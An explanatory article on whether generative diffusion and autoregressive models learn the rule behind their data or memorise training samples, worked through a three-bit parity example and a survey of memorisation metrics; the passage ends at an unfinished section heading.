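# Do generative models learn the underlying rule or memorise their training samples when data is finite?

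## What learning a rule and memorising mean, and why a perfect fit memorises

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a collection of samples, such as photographs or sentences, to produce more samples of the same kind. Image generators and large language models are examples. Because the collection is always finite, a network whose output looks right may have learned the rule the samples share, or it may be reproducing the samples themselves. With photographs the two are hard to tell apart, because nobody can write down the rule that makes an image a possible photograph. Much of the research therefore uses small artificial datasets whose rule the experimenters chose.

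One of the smallest useful examples uses strings of three bits, each + or − (short for +1 and −1), with the rule that the number of minus signs must be even. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, list the four strings that satisfy it: (+,+,+), (−,−,+), (−,+,−) and (+,−,−). If we train a model on only the first three, we can test whether it ever produces the fourth.

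Such data are *rule-governed*, meaning that every sample their distribution can produce satisfies a known constraint. A generated sample is *valid* if it satisfies the constraint and *novel* if it is not in the training set. Here (+,−,−) is the only string that is both, while (−,+,+) is novel but invalid. The *population distribution* is the true source of the samples, which here gives each of the four valid strings probability 1/4. The *empirical distribution* gives each of the three training strings probability 1/3 and every other string zero. A model that has perfectly learned the rule samples from the population distribution.

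*Memorisation* means producing exact or near-exact copies of training samples more often than a perfect learner of the rule would by chance. The comparison with chance matters because even a perfect learner of this tiny rule outputs a training string three times in four. This chance rate falls quickly as the strings get longer.

### How the two kinds of model train and generate

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that all generative models are trained to produce a distribution close to the population distribution. The population distribution is unknown and can't be evaluated, so training minimises an average loss over the N training samples instead.

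A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the formulation from *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022), each training step picks a training sample y and a noise level σ, and adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of y. The network receives the noisy point x and σ, and outputs an estimate D(x; σ) of the clean sample. The loss is the squared error ‖D(x; σ) − y‖², averaged over samples and noise. The function D is called the *denoiser*. Many papers instead use the *score*, the vector (D(x; σ) − x)/σ², which carries the same information and points from the noisy point towards more probable ones.

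To generate a sample, the sampler starts from pure noise at a large σ (80, in a set-up where the data have a standard deviation of about 0.5) and lowers σ in steps. A step from σ to a smaller σ′ moves the point a fraction 1 − σ′/σ of the way towards the denoiser's current output. Karras and colleagues add a correction to most steps for accuracy, but the last step, down to σ = 0, has no correction and moves the point all the way to the denoiser's output, so the generated sample is a value of D.

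An autoregressive model builds a sample one symbol at a time. Language models do this with tokens, which are words or parts of words. The method uses the chain rule of probability, which says that the probability of a whole string is the probability of its first symbol, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The network takes the symbols so far, called the context, and outputs a probability for each possible next symbol. The next-token loss is the sum over all positions of −log of the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next, averaged over the N training strings. To generate a string, the model draws a symbol from the network's probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats.

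### The exact minimiser of the denoising loss

In an appendix, Karras and colleagues derive what the denoiser would be if the network could represent any function and training reached the lowest possible loss.

Fix a noise level and look at one noisy point x. It could have come from any training sample yᵢ, with a Gaussian density that depends only on the distance from x to yᵢ. The contribution of x to the loss is therefore a sum over the training samples of that density times ‖D(x; σ) − yᵢ‖². The value of D at this x appears nowhere else in the loss, so one can choose it without regard to any other point. What remains is a weighted least-squares problem with a single unknown vector. Setting the gradient to zero gives the weighted mean, and the constant in front of the Gaussian cancels:

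D*(x; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The best denoiser on a finite set is thus a weighted average of the training samples, with much more weight on near samples than far ones. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, prove the equivalent statement for the score and show that emphasising some noise levels over others in training does not change the target. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, interpret the weight wᵢ as the probability, given x, that yᵢ was the sample to which noise was added. The original sample is hard to identify when there is a lot of noise, so the weights spread out, but when there is little noise, one training sample takes nearly all the weight.

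The unseen string x = (+,−,−) differs from each training string in exactly two bits. Each differing bit contributes 2² = 4, so all three squared distances are 8. Applied to x with σ = 0.5, the formula therefore gives each training string a weight of 1/3 and outputs their average, (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in which every coordinate has the wrong sign.

The population denoiser uses the same formula with the fourth string included in the sum. That string is at distance zero from x, so its unnormalised weight is 1, while each of the others has weight exp(−8/0.5) = exp(−16), about one ten-millionth. The output is (+,−,−) again, shrunk towards the origin by less than one part in a million. The other denoiser moves the string away only because the string was not in the training set.

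The disagreement is smaller at high noise. At σ = 2 the population denoiser also pulls the string inwards, to about (0.30, −0.30, −0.30), because at that noise level a point near (+,−,−) could well have come from another string.

In the three-bit case, D* is always an average of the three training strings, so it lies in the triangle they span. Because the final sampling step ends at D*, every generated sample lies in that triangle. The fourth string lies outside it, so the exact fit never produces that string, whatever the starting noise.

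Baptista and colleagues study the continuous version of the sampling process, with the exact minimiser in place of a network. They prove that every path approaches either a training sample or a boundary, meaning a set of points where two or more training samples are tied for nearest. They conjecture that the boundary cases have probability zero, and their numerical experiments agree. The string (+,−,−) lies on such a boundary. A path that passes through it at σ = 0.5 stays on the line of points equidistant from all three training strings and finishes at (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which rounds to (−,+,+) and breaks the rule. A small shift off that line removes the tie, and the weight then concentrates on the nearest training string as the noise falls. At (1, −0.9, −0.9), which is slightly nearer to (+,+,+) than to the other two, the weight on (+,+,+) is 53% at σ = 0.5, about 99% at σ = 0.2, and all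 but a few billionths at σ = 0.1.

The exact fit to the training strings has a lower training loss than the population denoiser, which follows the rule, at every noise level. At very high noise, x carries almost no information, so the exact fit outputs the mean of the three training strings, with an average squared error of 8/3. The population denoiser outputs the mean of all four strings, which is the origin, and its error on the training strings is 3. A network that had learned even parity perfectly could therefore still lower its training loss by no longer generating the fourth string.

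This argument didn't use the rule, so the formula holds for photographs as well as bits. Karras and colleagues computed it directly for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The three-bit example shows what the lowest loss corresponds to, but not whether a real network, with limited parameters and training, reaches it.

### The same fact for next-token prediction

A corresponding result holds for autoregressive models. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, splits the next-token loss into the entropy of the training data, which no model can change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training frequencies and the model's predictions, which is zero only when the two agree. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only if, after every context in the training set, the model gives each next symbol a probability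 equal to its frequency after that context in training, which is zero for symbols that never followed. When the context is the whole string so far, multiplying these predictions together gives the empirical distribution.

For the three training strings the numbers are as follows.

| Bits so far | Chance that + comes next, exact fit | Chance that + comes next, population |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/2 |
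| + | 1 | 1/2 |
| − | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +,+ | 1 | 1 |
| −,− | 1 | 1 |
| −,+ | 0 | 0 |
| +,− | not in the data | 0 |

The exact fit gives (+,−,−) probability zero because no training string has a minus as its second bit after an initial plus. The rule determines the third bit from the first two, and there the exact fit already agrees with the population in all three contexts that occur in training. So a network could complete the parity correctly in every one of those contexts and still never generate the missing string. If it did put some probability on a minus after the initial plus, it could reach a context that the training loss doesn't cover, and the third bit would depend entirely on how the network extends what it learned from the other contexts.

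Copying again has a lower loss than learning the rule. The exact fit gives each training string probability 1/3, for a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, per string. A model that has learned the rule gives each training string probability 1/4, for a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, per string.

Language models differ slightly from the diffusion case because they turn their raw outputs into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero. Thrampoulidis points out that a network with finite weights can therefore approach the minimum but not reach it, and gets closer as its weights grow without limit in a suitable direction. So a language model trained on the three strings does still produce the fourth, but perhaps too rarely to count as having learned the rule.

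Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, show that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can come close to this minimum with a single layer. It needs roughly as many parameters as the number of distinct contexts in the training text multiplied by the vocabulary size, and they prove that a broad class of models cannot do it with substantially fewer. They also trained such a transformer at about this size and got the loss down to the entropy of the data. The three strings contain six distinct contexts, counting the empty one, so any network of ordinary size has enough parameters. A large text corpus requires far more, and a model may well have too few.

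### Why the samples do not fix the rule

The three strings don't establish even parity as the right rule, so they don't show that the exact fit is wrong. There are eight strings of three bits. If a rule is a set of allowed strings, then a rule fits the data whenever its set includes the three that appeared. Each of the other five can be allowed or forbidden, so 32 rules fit. One is even parity. Another is "the second and third bits are never both minus", which is no harder to state. Unlike even parity, it forbids (+,−,−) and allows (−,+,+). A third allows only the three strings that appeared.

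The training loss ranks the list above both rules. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the strings it allows, its loss is the logarithm of the number of those strings: log 6 for the rule about the second and third bits, log 4 for parity, and log 3 for the list. Allowing fewer strings always lowers the loss, as long as all the training strings are included, so the loss is lowest when the model allows only the training strings.

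More data would eventually help. If someone drew fifty strings at random and never got (+,−,−), parity would be hard to believe, because under parity the chance of that is less than one in a million. A string's absence is evidence that the rule forbids it once the number of draws is large compared with the number of valid strings. That is easy to arrange with three bits, but Wang and colleagues use 36-bit strings, of which there are about 69 billion, and training sets that mostly contain thousands. Nearly every valid string is missing from such a set, whatever the rule, so a string's absence is almost no evidence that it is invalid.

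Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* that the number of possible distributions grows doubly exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, D bits make 2^D strings, and therefore 2^(2^D) possible sets of allowed strings. For continuous data such as images, the number of samples needed to estimate an arbitrary density grows exponentially with the dimension (*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, 2023). No feasible dataset is therefore large enough to identify the distribution unless something else limits the possibilities.

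*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one of the many distributions consistent with its training samples. In a neural network, it comes from the architecture, the optimiser, and choices such as when to stop training. It can arise without anyone intending it. A learner that went by the training loss alone would also have a bias, towards the list of training samples.

Zhao and colleagues tried to observe the bias directly by controlling what the training images had in common. One of their questions, similar to the three-bit case, was whether a model trained on red spheres, yellow spheres and red cubes would generate yellow cubes. They tested two older families of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. The models reproduced the combinations of attributes in the training set when there were around 20 of them, and also generated new combinations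 when there were around 80.

Their other results show that inductive bias can also cause errors. When hundreds of thousands of training images all showed exactly six dots, the models generated images with anywhere from four to nine. When the training images contained discs that were either 30% or 40% red, the most common output was 35% red, which had never appeared. These new kinds of image were invalid under the rule the experimenters had imposed. The same tendency to fill in gaps would be welcome with the yellow cube, if yellow cubes are in fact allowed, but is an error with the dots. Nothing in the training images distinguishes the two situations, so whether a bias helps depends on whether it suits the rule.

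### The puzzle

So the training objective rewards copying for both kinds of model, and the data do not determine the rule. Yet trained models often do not simply copy. Wang and colleagues trained diffusion models on 4,096 strings of 36 bits, with parity imposed separately on small groups of bits. For the easier versions of the rule, there was a long stretch of training in which nearly all the output was valid and hardly any of it was copied.

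The same discrepancy appears in images, where nobody knows the rule but copies can still be detected. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the exact minimiser recreates training samples unless N grows exponentially with the dimension. In practice, memorisation appears only for fairly small N and disappears long before N is exponentially large. Hunt and colleagues trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping halves of a dataset, and early in training the two networks turned the same starting noise into nearly the same picture. Exact fits could not have done this, because each would have returned images from its own half.

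Image classifiers with enough parameters to fit random labels still do well on new images, and theorists have spent a decade explaining how a perfect fit to the training data can coexist with good predictions. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that those explanations do not carry over to diffusion models. A classifier that fits every training label must still assign labels to new images, and those labels may be correct. A diffusion model at the global minimum of its loss reproduces only its training samples, so something must keep it from reaching that minimum if it is to generalise.

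However, falling somewhat short of the minimum is not enough. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) distinguishes overfitting the objective from memorising the samples, and cites experiments in which models overfit the objective but still generate novel samples. Baptista and colleagues mention an opposite example, in which a score with only a small estimation error still generates only the training data with Gaussian blur added. A model can also avoid copying without having learned anything about the rule. For example, if a model outputs all eight three-bit strings equally often, five-eighths of its outputs are novel and only half are valid.

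Marion and Wu call these two requirements *novelty* and *fidelity*, and consider the first largely explained. In their view, large models stop training long before they would memorise, and the open problem is what they learn in the meantime. Not everyone divides the problem this way. Different researchers point to the limited size of the network, the order in which it learns things during training, the possibility that each part of it may use only part of a sample, or the complexity of the rule itself. Each of these could plausibly keep a model from reaching the exact fit, but it is harder to explain why such a model should then produce (+,−,−) rather than (−,+,+).

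## How rule learning and memorisation are measured

When outputs are only three bits long, it is easy to see whether each one is valid and whether it is new. Larger experiments produce thousands of outputs at each of many points in training, so researchers use several metrics instead of inspecting each output. The same model can score well on some metrics and badly on others.

### Validity of wholes and parts

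If the experimenters know the rule, a short program can test every output against it. Wang and colleagues arrange their 36-bit strings as 6 × 6 images. Their rule, *group parity*, requires an even number of −1s in each group of G bits. A diffusion model outputs real numbers, so they check that each number is close to +1 or −1 (within 0.1, or 0.01 in a stricter version), then round the numbers and count the −1s in each group. They report the share of groups that satisfy the rule and the share of images in which every group does.

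The share of groups a model gets right can be much higher than the share of its images that are valid. If a model gets each of 12 groups right 90% of the time, independently, only 28% of its images are valid. Wang and colleagues define the *rule-learning time*, τ_rule, as the first step where the share of valid images reliably exceeds 90%. With 12 independent groups, that requires more than 99% of groups to be right.

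The chance level also depends on the group size, G. Random bits satisfy any one group half the time, so they satisfy all 12 groups of three once in 4,096 tries, but satisfy the rule half the time when all 36 bits form a single group. A validity of 50% is therefore strong evidence of learning at G = 3 and no evidence at G = 36.

When a rule relates the parts of a sample to each other, every part can be valid while the whole sample breaks the rule. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*, trained models on puzzles with three rows of three panels, where the same relation has to hold in every row (for example, each panel has one more object than the last). They call a row valid if it fits any of their 40 relations, and a puzzle consistent if all three rows fit the same relation. For five relations left out of training, the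 models produced some rows that fit, but no consistent puzzles.

Validity can't detect copying. A model that returns its training images scores 100%, and so does one that repeats a single valid image.

### Exact copies and the chance rate

The simplest measure of copying is the *memorisation ratio*, the share of generated samples that match a training sample. The match can be exact when the samples are strings of bits. Interpreting the ratio requires knowing how often a model that had learned the rule perfectly would generate a training sample by chance.

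A perfect learner draws every valid image with equal probability, so the chance that a draw repeats a training image is the number of training images (N) divided by the number of valid images. In a group of three bits, 4 of the 8 patterns are even. Each image has 36 bits, which make 12 such groups, so there are 4¹² = 2²⁴ valid images, or about 16.8 million. With 4,096 = 2¹² training images, a perfect learner repeats one of them on average once in 2²⁴/2¹² = 4,096 draws.

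Wang and colleagues also use the rule "exactly 3 of the 36 bits are +1". Only 36 × 35 × 34 / 6 = 7,140 images satisfy this rule, so a model that learned it perfectly from 4,096 of them would still generate a training image 4,096/7,140 = 57% of the time.

| Rule on 36 bits | Valid images | Chance rate with 4,096 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Even parity in groups of 2 | 262,144 | 1.6% |
| Even parity in groups of 3 | 16,777,216 | 0.024% |
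| Even parity in groups of 4 | 134,217,728 | 0.003% |
| Exactly 3 bits on | 7,140 | 57% |
| Exactly 4 bits on | 58,905 | 7% |

A perfect rule learner would have a memorisation ratio of 57% in the fourth row, a value that would be overwhelming evidence of copying in most of these rows. Fixed cut-offs can therefore mistake rule learning for memorisation. For parity, Wang and colleagues define the *memorisation time*, τ_mem, as the first step where the ratio reliably exceeds 10%. A perfect learner of the "exactly 3" rule would exceed 10% without having memorised anything. So would a perfect learner of parity in groups of two trained on 65,536 images, because the chance rate would then be 25%.

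The number of generated samples also matters. Wang and colleagues generate 2,048 at each check. At G = 3, a perfect learner would produce half a match among them on average, and three or more by luck only about 1.4% of the time. Under the "exactly 3" rule, a perfect learner would produce about 1,175 matches, give or take 22, so a small amount of real copying would be undetectable.

Wang and colleagues apply the same measure to single groups, where the chance rate can be close to 100%. Groups of 12 bits have 2,048 even patterns, and 4,096 training images contain 12,288 groups. That many random draws include about 99.8% of the patterns, so even a perfect learner would almost never produce a new valid group. Groups of 18 bits (G = 18) have 131,072 even patterns, and the training set contains about 6% of them, so new groups would show up easily.

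Exact matching can also miss copies, because a single altered bit prevents a match. Under group parity, two different valid images differ in at least two bits, so an output can reproduce 34 of the 36 bits of a training image, obey the rule, and still count as novel.

### Comparison with unseen samples

For most data, nobody can count the valid samples, so the chance rate can't be calculated directly. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky estimated it by generating a control set the same size as the training set, with 4,000 puzzles per relation, which they did not use for training. They then counted how many generated samples had an exact copy in each set. A model that had learned the rule perfectly should match both sets equally often, so only the excess matches with the training set indicate memorisation.

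Thirty-four percent of the panels from one of their diffusion models had an exact copy in the training set. This is not evidence of copying, because the match rate with the control set was about the same. A single panel is small enough to recur by chance. None of the 800,000 whole puzzles that the model generated during training had a copy in the training set.

With continuous data, researchers can test for memorisation by comparing distances between samples. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) divides each generated sample's distance to the nearest training sample by its distance to the nearest held-out sample, where each sample is a set of brain measurements. If generated samples are no more likely to be closer to the training set than to the held-out set, the ratio should be below 1 for half of them. It was below 1 for 49.8% of samples from one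 of the study's two networks and 50.0% from the other.

The two sets must be the same size and have the same make-up, and the neuroimaging study balanced them before the comparison. If the training set were twice as large, the nearest neighbour of a perfect learner's output would be a training sample two-thirds of the time. The comparison also can't detect a model that has learned nothing, because random noise is equally far from both sets.

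### Near copies in images and text

Two photographs almost never agree in every pixel, so image researchers look for near copies. A fixed distance is a poor criterion, because a plain picture of sky is close to many other pictures. The usual test compares two distances instead. For a generated image x, one finds the closest training image a₁ and the second closest a₂, and calls x a copy if

‖x − a₁‖ / ‖x − a₂‖ < 1/3.

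*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) uses these two neighbours to define the memorisation ratio. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) applies the test to 32,768 images at each check. It cites earlier work in which the one-third threshold agreed with human judgements of similarity.

The threshold for counting an image as a copy is a choice. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) already counts one when the nearest neighbour is 1.5 times closer than the second, a ratio of 2/3. Percentages computed with different thresholds are therefore not comparable. Researchers must also choose what fraction of samples must be copies to mark the onset of memorisation. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) uses a third and finds the same trends with a sixth and a twelfth, though the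 onset time itself may depend on the fraction chosen.

The test can also miss copies. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, a near-perfect copy is about equally close to both, so the ratio is near 1 and the test does not detect the copy. It can also miss partial copying. Suppose a 36-bit output differs from one training image in two bits and from the next closest in eight. Euclidean distance is proportional to the square root of the number of differing bits, so the ratio is √(2/8) = 1/2, and the output does not count as a copy.

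Pixel distance can also miss copies. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of copyrighted cartoon characters. A model may reproduce such a character in a new position, and the output is then far from every training image in pixel distance. Marion and Wu instead compare features from SSCD, a network built to detect copied images. They count an output as a copy if its features have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of some training image. This should catch more altered copies, but the result then depends on which images the network gives similar features.

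For text, Favero and colleagues use the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. They find the closest training text for each output, divide the distance by the length, and average over outputs. Unlike exact matching, this measure detects partial copying. But because it compares texts position by position, a single inserted character can make a copied passage look almost entirely new.

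Hamming distance also needs a chance baseline. With 4,096 training images under parity in groups of three, a perfect learner's output differs from its closest training image in only about 6 of 36 bits on average. Its outputs would therefore look 83% copied, even though only one in 4,096 is an exact copy. The relevant measure is the change from this baseline. Wang and colleagues found that generated images kept getting closer to the training set late in training, even before τ_mem and even among valid images that were not copies.

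### The gap between training and held-out loss

Researchers can also look for memorisation without generating samples, by comparing the model's loss on its training samples with its loss on held-out samples from the same source. If the model has learned only what the training samples have in common with other samples from that source, the two losses should be about the same. A lower loss on the training samples means that the model has learned something specific to them.

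The gap between training and test loss usually appears before the model starts producing copies. Bonnaire and colleagues consistently observed this lag when they used the nearest-neighbour test to detect copies. They attribute it to the network having to fit individual samples quite closely before its outputs collapse onto them. A loss gap is therefore an early sign of copying, but does not by itself show that the model copies.

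For diffusion models, the gap between training and held-out loss depends on the noise level. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measure it as (held-out loss − training loss) / training loss, separately at each level. In all the image models they tested, the gap was largest at intermediate noise. It is smaller at very low noise because the clean image is nearly visible, so any good denoiser can recover it whether or not it was in the training set. At very high noise, the best guess is close to the average image, which is about the same for the training and held-out sets.

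Wang and colleagues found the gap at noise levels between 0.2 and 2.0. In their data, bit strings that differ in one bit are a distance of 2 apart, and the closest valid images are 2√2 apart, so this is the range in which noise starts to make images hard to tell apart. Averaging the loss over all noise levels can make the gap harder to detect.

When the rule is known, computing the loss on a third set of samples can show both when a model learns the rule and when it begins to memorise. Wang and colleagues also computed the loss on random 36-bit images, nearly all of which break the rule. Early in training, the loss was the same on all three sets. The loss on random images separated from the others when the model learned the rule, and the training loss separated from the held-out loss when the model began to memorise.

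For an autoregressive model on groups of three, the value of the training loss can itself show memorisation. A model that has learned nothing about the rule has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per bit. A model that has learned the rule perfectly has two-thirds of that loss, 0.46, because the rule determines every third bit. A model that fits 4,096 training images exactly has a loss of log(4,096)/36, or 0.23. A training loss below 0.46 is possible only if the model has learned information about its particular training set.

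Marion and Wu point out that loss is a poor guide to output quality. It may also fail to show how close the outputs are to the training set. Kaiser and Kollmann cite a case in which held-out loss was still improving while generated samples moved closer to the training data. They therefore also stop the sampler partway, take the model's current estimate of the clean image, and compare its average similarity to the 20 nearest training images with that to the 20 nearest held-out images. In larger and longer-trained models, similarity to the training images was higher relative to similarity to the held-out images, which had not fallen.

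### Models trained on separate data

A more demanding test, which Hunt and colleagues used, compares the outputs of two networks trained on non-overlapping data and started from the same noise. If the outputs are nearly identical, they can't depend much on which images each network saw. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* introduced the test, with duplicates removed first so that the two training sets shared no images. With enough photographs of faces, the outputs became nearly identical.

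Agreement image by image is stronger evidence than equal training and held-out losses, because two networks can have the same average loss and still denoise individual images differently. Favero and colleagues repeat the comparison throughout training to see when the two models start to differ. They also fix the random noise that their sampler adds while generating an image.

Two networks can agree and both be wrong. The test measures *variance*, how much the learned function changes with the training sample, but not *bias*, the error that remains whatever the sample. Two models that generated all eight three-bit strings equally often could agree perfectly without having learned anything about parity. Networks with the same architecture probably share some of the errors it causes. For photographs, the main evidence against a large shared error is that the generated pictures look good, which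 the same work treats only as a qualitative indication.

In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (October 2026), Pai, Stančević and colleagues quantified this idea as *model information*. Many models are each trained on their own random dataset from the same source, and one of them is picked to generate a sample. Model information is the mutual information between the sample and the model, or how much the sample reveals about which model produced it. If training is deterministic, this is also how much the sample reveals about the training set.

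For the 36-bit images, model information is zero if every model has learned parity in groups of three perfectly, because a sample then carries no information about which model produced it. If every model instead copies its 4,096 training images, a sample is equally likely to be any of 2²⁴ valid images if the model is unknown and any of 2¹² if it is known, so model information is 24 − 12 = 12 bits. Under the "exactly 3" rule, complete copying gives only log₂(7,140/4,096) = 0.8 bits, because each training set contains most of the valid images. The measure therefore accounts for how often a valid sample would match a training image by chance.

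Pai and colleagues prove a bound that makes this connection general. On average, a model's memorisation ratio can exceed the chance rate by at most √(1 − e^(−I)), where I is model information in nats. At I = 0.01, the average excess is at most ten percentage points.

Mutual information between images and networks is normally very hard to compute. Pai and colleagues calculate it from how it changes with noise. At pure noise it is zero, since all models start from the same noise distribution. As the noise falls, it grows at a rate proportional to the average squared difference between a model's score and the score of the mixture of all the models. The mixture's score is an average of the individual scores, with more weight on models that are more likely to have produced the noisy point. Adding up this rate over the noise levels gives the mutual information. They stop at a small positive noise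 level because the total would be infinite for continuous images that are exact copies.

They trained four models for each setting, using two to estimate the mixture and two to measure the difference. In a check with clothing images, ten models gave nearly the same curves as four. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the memorisation ratio from the one-third test rose along a single curve when plotted against model information as a fraction of its maximum. They also used smaller models and datasets to predict, to within 7%, the model information of a larger model trained on 250,000 images.

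The estimate does not fall to zero even when all the models train on the same data, partly because random seeds differ, so small values are hard to interpret. Like the comparison of two networks, it also does not detect errors that all the models share, so models that all generate random bits have zero model information.

### Removing a training example

Similarity to a training image does not establish that the image caused the output. Dai and Gifford (MIT, August 2026) test causation directly in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They ask how a generated image would change if one training example had been absent and everything else, including the starting noise, had stayed the same. They repeat this for every training example and call the largest change the *counterfactual radius*. A small radius means that no single example was necessary for the output.

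Retraining a model once for every example would take far too much computation. Dai and Gifford instead train an ensemble of diffusion models on different subsets and average their outputs at each denoising step. They remove an example by dropping every component trained on it. Each example gets a unique binary code that lists which components train on it, and every code has the same number of 1s. This ensures that after one example is removed, every other example still has at least one remaining component trained on it. The number of components grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. With 20 components, there are 184,756 different codes with ten 1s each, in principle enough for their largest training set of 162,770 images.

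Across 24 ensembles on seven image collections, the radius shrank as the training set grew from 256 images upward. Dai and Gifford call this *attribution decay*. It also occurred when they removed all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. The decay could partly occur just because one image is a smaller share of a larger set. But when they kept the share constant, by dividing a collection of handwritten digits into 96 portions and removing a whole portion each time, the radius still shrank.

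A more serious worry is that averaging many components may itself dilute each image's influence. To check this, they trained 1,282 separate models from scratch on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, with one model trained on each full set and one for each image left out. The radius fell with these models too, but the sets are far smaller than those for which the claim matters most.

The results also show that the nearest-neighbour test can link an output to a training image that had little influence on it. One ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated a landscape whose closest training image was an eighteenth-century view by Thomas Jones. When Dai and Gifford removed all of Jones's works, the output hardly changed. Such false attributions became more common as training sets grew. In an extreme case, a perfect learner of the "exactly 3" rule shares 57% of its outputs with its training set,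 but removing any of those training images would not change what it generates.

However, a small radius does not rule out copying. If a photograph occurs twice in the training set, a model may reproduce it even if either copy is removed. Dai and Gifford suspect that a looser form of redundancy, in which many images share the same features, causes attribution decay in general. They also note that the trend describes averages, and that models trained on about a billion images still produce near copies at a rate of roughly one in a million.

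### FID and coverage

Image researchers most often judge quality with the *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID. It passes generated and real images through a network called Inception, summarises each set of features by its mean and covariance, and measures the distance between the two summaries, with a lower score being better. FID would be a convenient test for copying if a model's score against training images fell below its score against test images once it began to copy.

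In May 2026, Marion and Wu used models trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 to look for a difference between the generated images' distance to the training set and their distance to the test set. They found almost none at any point, even as the models went from generating new images to copying training images. A second score, the sliced Wasserstein distance, behaved the same way. They explain this with the triangle inequality, by which the two distances can differ by no more than the distance between the sets themselves. That distance is small because the training and test images come from the same source, so a model that copies its training set scores well against both sets.

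FID can still respond to memorisation indirectly. Favero and colleagues trained a model on 16,384 images and measured its FID against the whole of CIFAR-10. FID was lowest around τ_mem and rose afterwards as the outputs lost variety. But Pai and colleagues found that FID improved with larger training sets while the models were still copying, because a larger set of copies covers more of the distribution. It then got worse just after copying stopped, when the outputs were new but blurred. A change in FID therefore doesn't show whether novelty has risen or fallen.

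Means and covariances can also miss a rule. Under parity in groups of three, each bit is + half the time and any two bits are independent, as with random bits. So a Fréchet distance computed on the raw bits would be zero between a perfect learner and a model that outputs random bits. Inception features are richer than raw pixels, but they are not guaranteed to capture a given rule.

FID also combines quality and variety in one number, although a model can have either without the other. *Coverage* measures variety alone, as the share of all possible valid samples that a model can generate. A perfect learner covers all of them. Validity and novelty don't ensure full coverage, since a model could generate only the same thousand new, valid images.

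Coverage is easy to measure only when the valid set is small. Under the "exactly 3" rule, 2,048 draws from a perfect learner would contain about 1,780 different images, a quarter of the 7,140 valid ones, and seeing all of them would take about 67,000 draws. For parity in groups of three, seeing every valid image would take nearly 300 million draws.

Counting repeated outputs takes less work and helps show how many of the valid images a model can produce. If a model drew 2,048 images uniformly from all 16.8 million valid ones, the expected number of matching pairs would be 0.125. If it could produce only 1% of them, all equally often, it would produce about 12 pairs, which is easy to notice. At 10%, it would produce only about one, so the check detects only severe gaps in coverage.

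For natural images, precision and recall can serve as substitutes. Roughly, precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Marion and Wu consider that these measures partly remedy the failings of FID but lack formal guarantees.

### Which measures need a known rule

| Measure | Needs a known rule? | What else it needs |
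|---|---|---|
| Validity | Yes | Generated samples only |
| Calculated chance rate | Yes | The number of valid samples |
| Coverage of the valid set | Yes | Very many generated samples, unless the valid set is small |
| Exact match, nearest neighbour, Hamming distance | No | The training set |
| Unseen control set | No | Unseen samples, matched in number and kind |
| Training and held-out loss | No | Access to the model, and held-out samples |
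| Two models on separate data | No | Enough data to split |
| Model information | No | Several models, each with its own training set |
| Counterfactual radius | No | Retraining, or an ensemble built for the purpose |
| FID | No | A reference set of real images |

Apart from FID, the measures that work without a known rule all test how much a model depends on its training set or how closely its outputs resemble the training samples. They can show that a photograph generator does not copy, but not that it has learned the rules that determine which photographs are possible. Small artificial datasets are useful because researchers can test for both copying and rule learning, though they can't infer from a result about parity which rules a photograph generator has learned.

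Scientists know part of the rule behind some natural data, such as turbulent flows. A generated flow can look realistic and have roughly the right energy at each scale but still be physically wrong. In *Generative AI in Turbulence*, Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026) argue that researchers should also check conservation laws, the transfer of energy between scales, and the frequency of extreme events. The usual squared error is a poor substitute for these checks because it depends mainly on the largest, most energetic motions and is barely affected by the small, violent ones.

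## The view that models generalise when they are too small to memorise

A function that returns the training samples has the lowest training loss, but a network can return them only if its parameters store them in some form. The number of parameters is fixed, while the training set can keep growing. Once the number of samples, N, passes some threshold, they should no longer fit, and the network has to learn something that takes up less room, such as what the samples have in common. If this is right, memorisation disappears beyond that threshold. The threshold should rise with the network's *capacity*, meaning how much data it can fit, which depends roughly on its number of parameters.

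### The cost of a list and the cost of a rule

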